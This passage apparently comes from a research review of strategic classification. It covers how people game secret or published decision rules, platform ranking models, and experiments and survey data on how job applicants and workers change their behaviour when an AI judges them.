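A judge may prefer to keep its rule secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues think this is unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. In Germany, for example, campaigners asked the public to donate data to help reconstruct the secret credit score of the credit agency SCHUFA. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works.

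Keeping the rule secret can also make the judge less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that raises its standards to allow for gaming but does not publish them. In the résumé example, the employer has moved the pass mark from 0.6 to 0.84 because it expects suitable applicants to add keywords. A suitable applicant at 0.6 who believes the mark hasn't changed leaves her résumé as it is, and the employer rejects her. If she had known the rule, she would have added keywords and passed.

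Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the judge's error rate when people respond to a guess about the rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. In their model, everyone whose result changes because the rule is secret would have passed if it were published. Some of those people are unqualified, so secrecy can occasionally reduce the judge's errors. But it is certain to increase them when the share of people affected is more than about twice the error rate of the best possible rule.

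"Strategic Classification in the Dark" estimates how much a lender's error rate rises when its decision rule is secret, using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending website whose users also form a social network. In the simulation, each applicant guessed the rule from a sample of other people's results and changed her application accordingly. Secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants saw few results, and by about four when they saw 4,096. People with few contacts suffered most. One simulated applicant would have received a loan if she had left her application alone, but almost all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, made changes and was refused.

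Creators are in much the same position when they compare results on forums, and those with many contacts probably guess the rule better. However, nobody observed real borrowers making these changes, and the comparison is between secret and published versions of a rule that already accounts for gaming, so it does not show that a judge with an ordinary rule should publish it. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for accuracy.

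Later work studies repeated decisions and partial disclosure. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who cannot see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. The judge can then make more mistakes in the worst case, and the number grows as old rules have more influence on people's guesses. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a result by Cohen and colleagues in which a judge becomes more accurate by releasing part of its information. LinkedIn and X do something similar when they name the signals they use but not the weights.

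### Rules that change their own data

Many systems that judge people are trained on the behaviour of people who have already adapted to them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and treats strategic classification as a special case. A ranker's predictions are another case, because a video predicted to do well gets more exposure and may do well for that reason. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which the designer fits a model to the data, and people's reactions to the model then change the data.

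Suppose the employer refits its scoring rule every year. Applicants pad their résumés in response to last year's keyword weight, w, and the most accurate weight for the padded résumés is 0.4 − 0.5w. Starting from 0.40, the weight goes to 0.20, then 0.30, 0.25 and 0.275, and it settles near 0.27. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because the rule is the best fit for the data it produces. A different rule might still be better overall, since it might lead applicants to write more informative résumés.

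If applicants respond three times as strongly, the formula becomes 0.4 − 1.5w, and the weight never settles. After a year at 0.4, the formula gives a negative weight, so an employer that doesn't use negative weights ignores keywords. Applicants then stop padding, keywords become informative again, and the next year's weight returns to 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which retraining does settle, with close to the lowest achievable error. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the theory assumes that people's features change smoothly when the rule does, and doesn't need to describe what each person wants.

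Retraining gives a ranker some protection against gaming, because a trick that doesn't engage viewers stops predicting engagement. An employer that uses a general-purpose language model with a fixed prompt has no such protection, so padding that works this year will work next year. The model's developers may eventually replace it, but they train new models partly on text that older models wrote. The 2023 review *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with Perdomo's paper, reports a proof that repeatedly retraining a model on its own output also converges, provided the generated material is a small enough share of the training data.

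### Clickbait and quality

In the models so far, a judge decides about each person separately. But creators compete for the same viewers, and viewers can leave. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) includes both facts in a model of a platform that ranks by engagement.

Each of two or more creators makes one item and decides how much quality and how much gaming to put into it. Gaming covers anything that increases engagement but makes the item worse for the viewer, such as a misleading title. A viewer then arrives, and the platform shows her whichever item has the highest engagement score among those she would be willing to watch. She watches only if the item is at least as good for her as doing something else. The creator whose item appears receives 1, and all the creators pay their production costs. In the version of the model that Immorlica and colleagues base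 on Twitter:

engagement = quality + gaming

viewer's benefit = quality − gaming / t + a

creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming

The viewer's tolerance for gaming is t, and a is her benefit from an item with no quality and no gaming. The cost of gaming, γ, is at least 0 and less than 1, so gaming always raises engagement at a lower cost than quality does. Creators know these formulas and the range of viewers' tolerances. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no creator can do better by changing only their own plan. In equilibrium, creators choose at random from a range of items, because rivals could narrowly beat a predictable choice.

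Suppose all viewers have t = 1 and a = 1. A viewer will put up with gaming of 1 even if the item has no quality. If the creator increases gaming to 1.4, she must add 0.4 of quality to keep the viewer, and gaming of 1.8 requires 0.8. She never adds more quality than that, because extra gaming gains engagement with less effort. The items with the most gaming therefore also have the most quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever gaming takes some effort and viewers are all alike. When viewers differ in tolerance, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind of viewer but not necessarily across the whole platform.

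They checked the prediction against an existing survey in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about tweets from their personalised and chronological feeds. They used users' ratings of how angry the author seemed as a proxy for gaming, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was close to zero.

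This is weak support because likes are a form of engagement, and the model assumes that gaming raises engagement. Angry tweets would therefore get more likes even if they were no better than calm ones. A proper test needs a measure of quality that anger cannot inflate, such as fact-checkers' ratings.

In the model, viewers can get lower-quality items when gaming takes more effort. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator puts in more than 1 unit of effort. If gaming takes no effort, she can put the whole unit into quality and add gaming of 2. If each unit of gaming takes 0.5 units of effort (γ = 0.5), she has to keep up with her rivals' gaming, and the most she can manage is gaming of 1.33, which takes 0.67 units and leaves 0.33 for quality. With two creators, the average quality of the items viewers watch is 0.67 when gaming takes no effort and 0.14 when γ is 0.5. Immorlica and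 colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would no longer waste effort working them out.

That advice needs qualifying, because viewers in this model care about more than quality. When gaming takes no effort, creators do so much of it that the viewer's benefit falls to zero in the example. When γ is 0.5, the average benefit is about 0.08, because some items have little gaming. Making gaming harder therefore lowers quality here but leaves viewers slightly better off. If the platform picked items at random, creators would have no reason to put in any effort, and viewers would get the full benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random selection is better for viewers than ranking by engagement whenever viewers are alike and a is positive, although ranking by engagement can be better when viewers differ.

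If viewers vary widely in how much gaming they tolerate, creators each aim at a small group and put little work into quality, so it can be poor even when gaming takes no effort. Ranking by quality can then produce more total engagement than ranking by engagement. A platform can't observe quality directly, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that occasional feedback from viewers might be a good enough substitute.

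In this model, creators invest in quality only because viewers can leave. If viewers couldn't leave, creators would put everything into gaming, which raises their score more for the same money. A language-model judge has no such viewers, so some later check by a person, such as an interview, would have to give the people being judged a reason to invest in quality.

### Exposure as a form of pay

A platform also has reasons to show people items that don't match them best. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026, revised October) treat exposure as a wage. In their model, creators differ in ability, and the quality of their work is their ability multiplied by their effort. Creators work because they want attention, an assumption Chen and colleagues support with Srinivasan's findings from Reddit. The platform divides viewers' limited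 attention between creators' posts and advertisements, and earns money only from the advertisements.

In this model the platform sometimes recommends a post that is not worth the viewer's time. The extra exposure encourages the creator to work harder, which makes the post better for the creator's other viewers and keeps them on the platform to see advertisements. Chen and colleagues call these recommendations attention subsidies. The platform may subsidize the most able creators by recommending their posts even to viewers who have no interest in the subject.

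The platform subsidizes only some creators. It gives no exposure to those of low ability, because they would produce poor work even with an audience. Those just above a certain level of ability get a substantial amount, and in the model no creator gets a small amount. Because of this "attention cliff", creators of nearly equal ability could get very different results, which many would attribute to luck or suppression. Niche subjects can disappear from the platform, because their small audiences make fewer creators worth supporting.

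If the platform can also pay money, then under a mild extra condition it rewards less able creators with exposure alone and the most able with both exposure and money. When advertising becomes more profitable, attention is worth more to the platform, so it pays creators more and makes fewer irrelevant recommendations to reward them. Real payment schemes such as YouTube's also exclude small channels, but they use subscribers and viewing hours, which are only rough measures of ability. The paper does not test the theory with data.

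An employer has no similar reason to encourage the people it rejects. Exposure costs a platform little money and keeps creators working, whereas an interview takes staff time and may benefit only the applicant. The idea of subsidised attention therefore applies much more to platforms than to hiring software.

### When new videos outnumber the viewers who could test them

Rankers partly learn how good a new item is by showing it to people. Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *After One-Click Video* that this will stop working if AI makes the supply of videos large enough. Zou's team used to spend five days making a five-minute science video. By autumn 2026 they could make three to five a day by asking a language model to write a program that draws every frame, and they estimate that they could make twenty a day without quality checks.

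Suppose a platform gives each new video some trial views, and the number of new videos rises tenfold. The platform can keep the total number of trial views fixed, so that each video gets a tenth as many and luck has more influence on which ones pass. Or it can keep the number per video fixed, so that trials take up ten times as much of users' viewing time. If trials took up 10% of viewing before, they would now take up all of it.

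Accurate trials do not solve the problem if good videos become rare. Zou and Xu imagine a trial that passes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. If 5% of new videos are good, the trial passes 45 good ones and 95 mediocre ones out of every 1,000, so about a third of those that pass are good. If only 0.05% are good, that share falls below 0.5%.

They also simulated a platform that tested videos in three rounds, on 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers. At first, almost every video that reached the top round was good. When the supply of new videos grew tenfold but the number of good ones stayed the same, only about 12% of the videos in the top round were good. When the new videos were designed to do just well enough in the trials, a threefold increase in supply reduced the share to about 7%.

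All these numbers are illustrative, and Zou and Xu did not fit them to any platform's data. When they varied the settings one at a time, good videos fell below half of the top round once supply reached between about 3 and 40 times its original level. In the simulation, each video's ranking also depends only on its own trial views. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) describes a YouTube ranking method that applies what it learns about one video to similar ones, which should reduce the number of trials each new video needs. The reduction is smaller when the software cannot easily distinguish a careful video from a mass-produced copy.

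Zou and Xu recommend that machines check that routine videos meet a minimum standard and that trusted experts select the more ambitious ones. Zou has a stake in this proposal, since the Chinese platform WeChat invited him to test the expert role in October 2026. A language-model judge can read any number of essays without using up an audience's attention. But if AI tools bring an employer thousands of extra applications from unsuitable people, they will make up a larger share of those who pass even an accurate screener, just as more mediocre videos pass an accurate trial when more are uploaded.

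### Assumptions that creators do not meet

Most of these models assume that people know the rule. Immorlica's creators know exactly how engagement depends on gaming, but one of Choi's interviewees felt she understood YouTube's algorithm no better after eight years. Ghalme and colleagues relax this assumption. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) also relaxes it, and lets people be unsure how one feature affects another. People in that model put in enough effort to make passing reasonably likely, which seems closer to how an applicant prepares for a screener whose rule she doesn't know.

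The models also assume that people compare every option and choose the best. Milli and colleagues doubt that people do so, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave behavioural biases to future work. Even when people can see a rule, they may misjudge its weights, which experiments can test. Some creators know what would raise their numbers and refuse to do it, like the man who made playlists to his own taste. A model can treat such reluctance as a penalty for making the change, but the modeller then has to find out how large it is for each person.

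Acharya, Vangala and colleagues say that models of this kind also usually assume viewers' preferences never change. Their own model, in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024), makes the same assumption. In it, creators who compete for engagement each concentrate on a single feature of content, and they specialise more when the platform shows viewers only the closest matches. They also cite other work in which recommendations alter what viewers like, including one model where creators change as well, though not by choosing strategically. Most of this theory therefore doesn't cover a cooking channel whose feud videos bring in an audience that wants more feuds.

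Assuming that tastes are fixed is more reasonable when the judge is a language model, which changes only when someone updates it or changes its prompt. Strategic classification gives each person one move, which also suits a job applicant better than a creator, who can post again the next day.

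## Experiments on people who know an AI will judge them

Formal models assume that people work out the best response to the judge they face. Experiments can test this by randomly telling some people that software will judge them and others that a person will, then comparing what the two groups do. Assignment is random, so a systematic difference between the groups must come from what people think of the judge. Platform records can't isolate this effect, because every creator on a platform faces the same ranker, and nobody knows what they would have made if a human editor had chosen which posts to promote.

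### The AI assessment effect

When people believe an AI will assess them, they describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) call this the AI assessment effect in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, which reports 12 studies of it with 13,342 participants.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told half of them that an AI would assess how they approached a task and the other half that a person would, without saying what the task was. Participants then rated statements about themselves on a seven-point scale. On analytical statements, such as "I would figure things out logically", the AI group averaged 6.00 and the human group 5.59, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations. This means roughly two thirds of the AI group would rate themselves as more analytical than the average member of the human group.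 On intuitive statements, such as "I would go by what felt good to me", the AI group scored lower, averaging 4.20 against 4.82, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations. In four further studies with slightly different wording and settings, the gaps ranged from 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations.

The gap was 0.30 in a sample of 1,166 people chosen to match the American population. A few days earlier, Goergen and colleagues had measured the participants' knowledge of AI, attitudes toward it, personality and experience applying for jobs, to see who was most affected. People who knew more about AI were no less likely to change how they described themselves. Only age made a significant difference, with a weaker effect among older people, and one significant result among so many tests could be chance.

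People also try to impress human judges. In another study, participants who described themselves without expecting any assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. Those expecting a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those expecting an AI averaged 5.85, so the shift was more than twice as large with the AI. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be accepted with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of them would probably have scored above 6 anyway, because people rarely answer a questionnaire identically twice. An employer could raise the pass mark to offset the higher scores, but that would penalise applicants who had described themselves candidly.

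These participants answered questions about imaginary applications, but four later experiments offered a real reward, a place in a pool of research participants. Each person ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least typical of themselves. Goergen and colleagues added up the ranks of the four analytical traits. The sum is 10 if all four come first, 26 if all four come last, and 18 if the person shows no overall preference.

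| Participants | Median, AI judge | Median, human judge | Median, third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 16 | 18 | none |
| 2,321 | 18 | 20 | 20 (AI judge, after listing reasons their expectations of it could be wrong) |
| 2,370 | 19 | 20 | 21 (AI judge, after explaining why it might value intuition) |
| 2,330 | 18 | 20 | 19 (AI judge first, human makes the final decision) |

The effect appeared every time but was small. In the first of these experiments, a random person from the group with the AI judge would have a more analytical ranking than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of this size would decide few individual applications, but it could noticeably change the mix of people an employer selects from thousands of applicants.

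### Why people do it, and whether a human in charge stops it

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to feeling. The college applicants rated how far their assessor would prioritise analytical traits, averaging 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the person. That gap, 1.23 standard deviations, is much larger than the gap in their self-descriptions. In a statistical analysis, the belief accounted for about 0.30 of the 0.41 points by which the AI group rated itself more analytical. But this shows only that the belief and the self-ratings are correlated. People who think of themselves as analytical may simply assume that any sensible judge would value that.

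The researchers therefore tried to change the belief. In the experiment with 2,321 people, one group wrote reasons why their expectations of the algorithm could be wrong, and then ranked their traits much as the human-judge group did. In the experiment with 2,370 people, the researchers told one group that it was a misjudgment to think an algorithm can't process emotions and intuition, and asked for a reason why it might focus on these. These participants presented themselves as less analytical than the people who expected a human judge.

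This is good evidence that beliefs about the judge cause the effect, but two details complicate it. When the researchers tested the milder exercise beforehand, it closed only about half of the gap in belief, yet in the main experiment it closed the whole gap in behaviour, so some participants may have taken it as a hint about which ranking the researchers wanted. Many more people also quit the group that had to write (196, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups), so those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

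Many employers say that AI does the early screening and a person makes the final decision. In the last experiment in the table, this arrangement produced a median of 19, halfway between the results for an AI alone and a human alone. The promise of a human decision reduced the effect but did not remove it, perhaps because applicants expected the AI to reject them before a person saw their answers.

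Goergen and colleagues also tested real applicants. They advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelance site Upwork and said that an AI would assess applications for one and a person for the other. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Ratings averaged 4.41 for the job assessed by AI and 4.02 for the job assessed by a person, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations. The researchers could not assign freelancers strictly at random on the site, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.042). But the gap is close to those in the questionnaires, so the effect doesn't seem limited to imaginary applications.

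Nobody had told these people that the AI preferred analytical applicants. They were acting on a folk theory, as creators do, and it may well be false. A language model that scores applicants on warmth or originality could rate these people lower. In the study with three kinds of assessment, people expecting an AI also presented themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less concerned with ethical and social matters. An employer looking for a social worker could lose good candidates this way. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025), an article for managers by Goergen and colleagues, advises companies to tell candidates what the AI evaluates and to check regularly whether candidates are starting to sound alike.

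### Writing captions for ChatGPT or for a graduate student

People can describe themselves differently without changing what they do, so *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) tested whether the judge also affects their work, in a November 2024 experiment with 208 online workers in the United States. Each wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. Workers received $8 for taking part and $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture.

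The researchers told 105 of the workers that ChatGPT would score the captions and 103 that a graduate student would. Both judges were to score how interesting, effortful and accurate each caption was. Bonuses depended on rank, so workers had no reason to care whether one judge was more generous. Afterwards GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three graduate students each graded all the captions out of 9.

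| | Written for ChatGPT | Written for a graduate student |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from graduate students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

ChatGPT gave lower grades to workers who wrote captions for it than to workers who wrote them for a person. The workers writing for ChatGPT had changed how they worked because of it, perhaps to suit it. The graduate students, however, slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT.

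Much of the disagreement between the graders comes from how they rewarded length. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to the graduate students' grades and about half a point to ChatGPT's. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer than those written for a person, which would add roughly 0.22 points to the students' grades and 0.11 to ChatGPT's. The students graded the captions written for ChatGPT 0.10 points higher, and ChatGPT graded them 0.27 lower. Without the added length, the students would have graded them about 0.12 lower and ChatGPT about 0.38 lower. In the full analysis, both graders scored captions written for ChatGPT between 12% and 21% of a standard deviation below captions of equal length written for a person.

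Whether an employer should worry depends on what the captions are for. The comparison at equal length suggests that people took less care over each line when they expected an AI to read it. But an employer who valued what the graduate students valued would have received slightly better captions by telling workers that an AI would judge them, because they wrote more. ChatGPT's grades are firmer evidence of lower quality, since they were lower both before and after the adjustment for length.

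The time saved came from pasting. Typed captions took workers almost three times as long as captions containing pasted text, and once Almog and colleagues took pasting into account, the two groups were equally quick. Pasting rose by 9.7 percentage points, nearly doubling, but 26 people pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. They therefore account for at least 468 of the roughly 636 captions with pasted text, or nearly three quarters, so the size of the increase depends heavily on how many of them happened to be in each group.

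It is still plausible that people use more outside help when no person will read the result. Almog and colleagues cite a study in which people assessing applications for NGOs marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, without being asked to. Workers in the caption experiment were also reluctant to admit to such help. Only 13 of the 208 said they had used a tool like ChatGPT, but when offered $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 predicted that it would.

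The workers apparently misjudged the human judges as well. Those writing for a graduate student wrote shorter captions than those writing for ChatGPT, and Almog and colleagues suspect they did so because they thought a person would prefer something concise and polished. But the students rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did.

Pride may explain some of the extra care. Workers were asked how happy a high score from their judge would make them, apart from the money. Those with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. Srinivasan's unpaid Reddit users also posted more after a little approval from people. If an AI's approval means less, a company that replaces human judges with AI gives up a free incentive, though it saves money on grading. Grading every caption cost Almog and colleagues $11.67 with ChatGPT, apart from a day's programming, and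 $6,480 with the graduate students.

### Showing people the weights

The caption writers knew the criteria but not how their judge applied them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested whether people respond well when they can see the exact weight of each criterion. The researchers asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed how much each part of the application counted. Participants had ten hours to divide between two parts (a résumé and a cover letter) or among four (adding an interview and a LinkedIn profile). Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by 1.

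Suppose the résumé has a weight of 0.75 and the cover letter 0.25. These figures are invented, but the best plan is the same as in the study. Each of the first four hours on the résumé adds 3.75 points to the total, each of the next four adds 1.88, and each hour after that adds 0.75. An hour on the cover letter adds 1.25 points at first, so the best way to divide ten hours is eight on the résumé and two on the cover letter, which adds 25 points.

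Most people did not find this plan. Only 5 of 24 participants gave the best answer when there were two unequal weights, and only 1 of 24 did when there were four. On average, participants in the two-part version gave the more important part 2.13 hours too few and the less important part 2.13 hours too many. In the four-part version, they gave the most important part 4.11 hours too few and the least important part 1.76 hours too many. With equal weights, 35 of 52 participants gave a best answer.

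Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this with a formula that psychologists use for the way people misjudge probabilities:

perceived weight = exp(−(−ln(true weight))^γ)

When γ is 1, people see the largest weight as it is. A smaller γ makes a large weight look smaller and leaves more for the others. For the two-part version, the researchers estimate that γ was at most 0.64 for people who put too little into the résumé. In the example, a résumé weight of 0.75 would then look like 0.64, and the cover letter's 0.25 like 0.36. Someone who saw the weights this way would spend six hours on the résumé and four on the cover letter. She would gain 23.75 of the possible 25 points, a loss of only 5%.

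A simpler explanation is that many people just spread their time around. With two parts, an even split would put five hours into each, three too few for the more important one. The average participant was off by 2.13 hours, or 71% of those three hours. With four parts, an even split gives the most important one 5.5 hours too few and the least important one 2.5 too many. The average errors were 75% and 70% of those amounts. Even splitting would also explain why people did so well with equal weights, where an even split is a correct answer. The researchers raise a similar possibility, noting that 18 of the 24 people in the hardest version put time into the LinkedIn profile, where spending any time didn't help.

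Under either explanation, people respond to a published rule more weakly and less uniformly than the formal models predict. This may help the judge, since people who misread a rule are worse at gaming it, but Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that it can also hurt. If well-qualified applicants put their effort in the wrong place and narrowly fail, the judge loses people it wanted to accept.

### Earning money from phone habits in Kenya

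Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps that use a person's phone activity to estimate whether she will repay. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some borrowers try to influence this estimate. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight copied the main features of these apps in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Financial regulations prevented them from lending money, so their app paid weekly rewards based on how people used their phones. Over 27 weeks, it recorded calls, texts, battery charging and much else. They revised their estimates in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

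In the early months the app paid for one behaviour at a time, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. People did more of whatever earned money, especially when it took little effort. The researchers assumed that the effort of changing a habit grows with the square of the change, which gives a simple rule:

change in behaviour = payment per action / difficulty of the action

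The estimated difficulty was 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. Paying one cent per action would therefore produce about 33 extra texts a week, two extra outgoing calls or one extra incoming call. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, possibly to ask friends to call them.

After collecting the app data, the researchers asked online workers and experts how hard these changes would be, according to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The answers implied that making calls was about 1.4 times as hard to change as sending texts, but in the experiment it was about 14 times as hard.

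In the final weeks the app rewarded people for resembling a certain type of person. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, "if the Sensing app guesses that you are a high-income earner". Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn for any number of calls or texts.

People who could not see the formula tended to guess wrong. Across all the types, only 38.5% of the measured changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% among people who saw it. The formula for high earners paid for calls and deducted money for texts, but people who had to guess made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, though neither change was statistically significant. Changing behaviour to earn more from the formula is gaming by the definition used for creators, since making more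 calls doesn't make anyone richer.

### A rule built to expect gaming

Björkegren and colleagues compared two ways of writing the formula. The standard method finds the phone habits that best predict income when nobody has a reason to change them. The other method first predicts how much people will change each habit once it earns them money, then chooses the formula that will work best after those changes.

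Some people are better at gaming the formula than others, so the designers can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone. In Nairobi, people near the top of the range found it about twice as easy to change their habits as people near the bottom. If a one-cent payment leads one person to send 44 extra texts and another to send 22, the formula may treat the 22-text difference as a difference in income. The second method therefore relies less on habits that are easy to change. For high earners, it cut the deduction for each text sent from about 0.40 cents to 0.11, ignored texts received and kept most of the payment for calls.

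The table shows the typical error in the weekly payments, averaged over all types of people. The error is the gap between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid given her true characteristics.

| Formula | Participants could not see it | Participants could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built to expect gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. When the formula designed to account for gaming was published, its error was only 9.3% higher than that of the standard formula kept secret. An organisation that has to disclose its rule, perhaps by law, could therefore avoid more than half of the loss of accuracy by planning for gaming.

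The advantage may be smaller elsewhere. According to the 2026 appendix, the researchers favoured types of person for which the two formulas differed substantially, and such cases may be unusually sensitive to gaming. For high earners alone, the published formulas had errors of $3.68 and $3.48, a difference well within the margin of error. Phone habits also predicted income poorly, accounting for about 3% of the variation between people. Every formula used at most three habits so that participants could read it on a small screen, whereas a ranker or a language model has no formula that short.

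The evidence is mixed on whether secrecy helps the judge. Ghalme and colleagues simulated a lender whose rule already allowed for gaming, and found that the lender made more mistakes when it kept the rule secret. In the Nairobi experiment, the formula designed to account for gaming was more accurate when it was secret. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulated lender either granted or refused a loan, so a good applicant who failed to adapt got nothing. The Nairobi app paid on a sliding scale, so failing to adapt changed a person's payment only slightly.

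### People who think they are teaching an AI

People may also change their behaviour when an AI is learning from them, even if it isn't scoring them. A team led by Lauren Treiman asked people to play a bargaining game and told some of them that they were training an AI to play it. These players adjusted their behaviour to appear fairer, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Treiman found this encouraging but warned that other people might have different agendas.

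This matters for AI judges because many of them learn from records of human behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues based their formulas on weeks in which phone habits earned nothing, to see how people normally behaved. Treiman's result suggests that removing the rewards may not be enough if people know what the data is for. If a company tells its recruiters that an AI will learn from their decisions, they may choose more fairly than usual, and the AI would learn from these fairer decisions. Others might deliberately teach it their prejudices. Bucher describes Facebook users as having a similar influence on the ranker.

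### How these experiments compare with creators' work

The experiments support the formal models' central assumption that people respond to what a judge rewards and prefer the responses that take the least effort. The Nairobi participants followed this pattern closely when they could see a formula and a calculator. But the models also assume that people choose the best response, and most of Ebrahimi's participants did not, even when they could see the weights. When the rule was hidden, people often changed their behavior in the wrong direction.

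Creators make similar mistakes, but they can keep testing their ideas. One YouTube creator whom Choi and colleagues interviewed expected an eating video to do well, but soon saw from its view count that it hadn't. The caption writers produced 20 captions without learning how any had done, because a bonus depended on how a caption ranked against everyone else's. Applicants in Goergen's studies described themselves once or twice. The Nairobi participants were most like creators, since the app paid them every week for months. But it also set them a new challenge each week, so they had little chance to improve at any one challenge.

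These experiments therefore apply more to job applicants than to creators. An applicant who wrongly believes that AI prefers analytical people will probably get no feedback to correct her, and may carry the belief into her next application. Creators do get feedback, so they may notice when a theory they hold is false.

Creators can adjust with each video and end up far from where they started, whereas Goergen's participants adjusted only once, most of them in the same direction. Employers should expect applicants to become more alike, which the average change per application would not show.

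Larger stakes could change the results in either direction. Participants could earn $1 for a caption or about $10 for a good week in Nairobi, while a job is worth a year's salary. People with that much to gain may try harder to find out what the AI rewards, for instance by testing drafts on a chatbot, which could replace their belief about analytical traits with a more accurate one. They may also try harder to game the AI's judgment. The Upwork result suggests only that real applicants for a small job behave much like people filling in questionnaires.

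The results may also become outdated quickly, because they depend on what people think AI is like. Goergen and colleagues told participants about an "AI" or an "algorithm" without describing it, and a short paragraph about intuition was enough to reverse the effect. Someone who has spent a year talking to a sympathetic chatbot may not think of AI as cold and calculating. The system's design also matters. In studies of video interviews by Suen and Hung, which Goergen and colleagues cite, some designs of AI interviewer led candidates to fake more and others less.

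## Field evidence from hiring

Evidence from real hiring comes mainly from large collections of résumés and the records of a freelance marketplace. It shows how applicants adapt, both openly and by deception, when software may read their applications. Tests on language models give some idea of how much those adaptations change an applicant's chances.

### How common AI screening is

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring differ widely, partly because surveys ask different people. The US Census Bureau found that 19.8% of American firms were using AI for any purpose in early May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Eurostat found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

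SHRM, an American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, which includes scheduling interviews as well as reading résumés. The share using AI anywhere in HR was 39% overall and 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees.

Applicants encounter AI screening more often than the share of firms using it suggests, because large employers are more likely to use it and fill more jobs. Suppose 90 small firms hire one person each and ten large firms hire 50 each. If 10% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones screen with AI, only 15 of the 100 firms use it, but they fill 309 of the 590 jobs, or 52%.

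Companies that sell résumé services report higher figures. In Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 79% of 1,000 American hiring managers said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications. In another company's poll, reported in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejected applicants before a person saw them. The 35% and 65% figures are unlikely to both be right for the country as a whole.

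AI interviews, in which software asks the questions by chat, voice or video, have spread quickly. Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* reports that 63% of American job seekers surveyed in 2026 had faced one. The British figure was 47%, according to HR Grapevine's *Half of UK jobseekers have faced an AI interview* (2026). Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed active job seekers, who may have applied for dozens of jobs. If each application had a 5% chance of leading to an AI interview, someone who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one. Most job seekers could therefore have had an AI interview even if most employers didn't use them.

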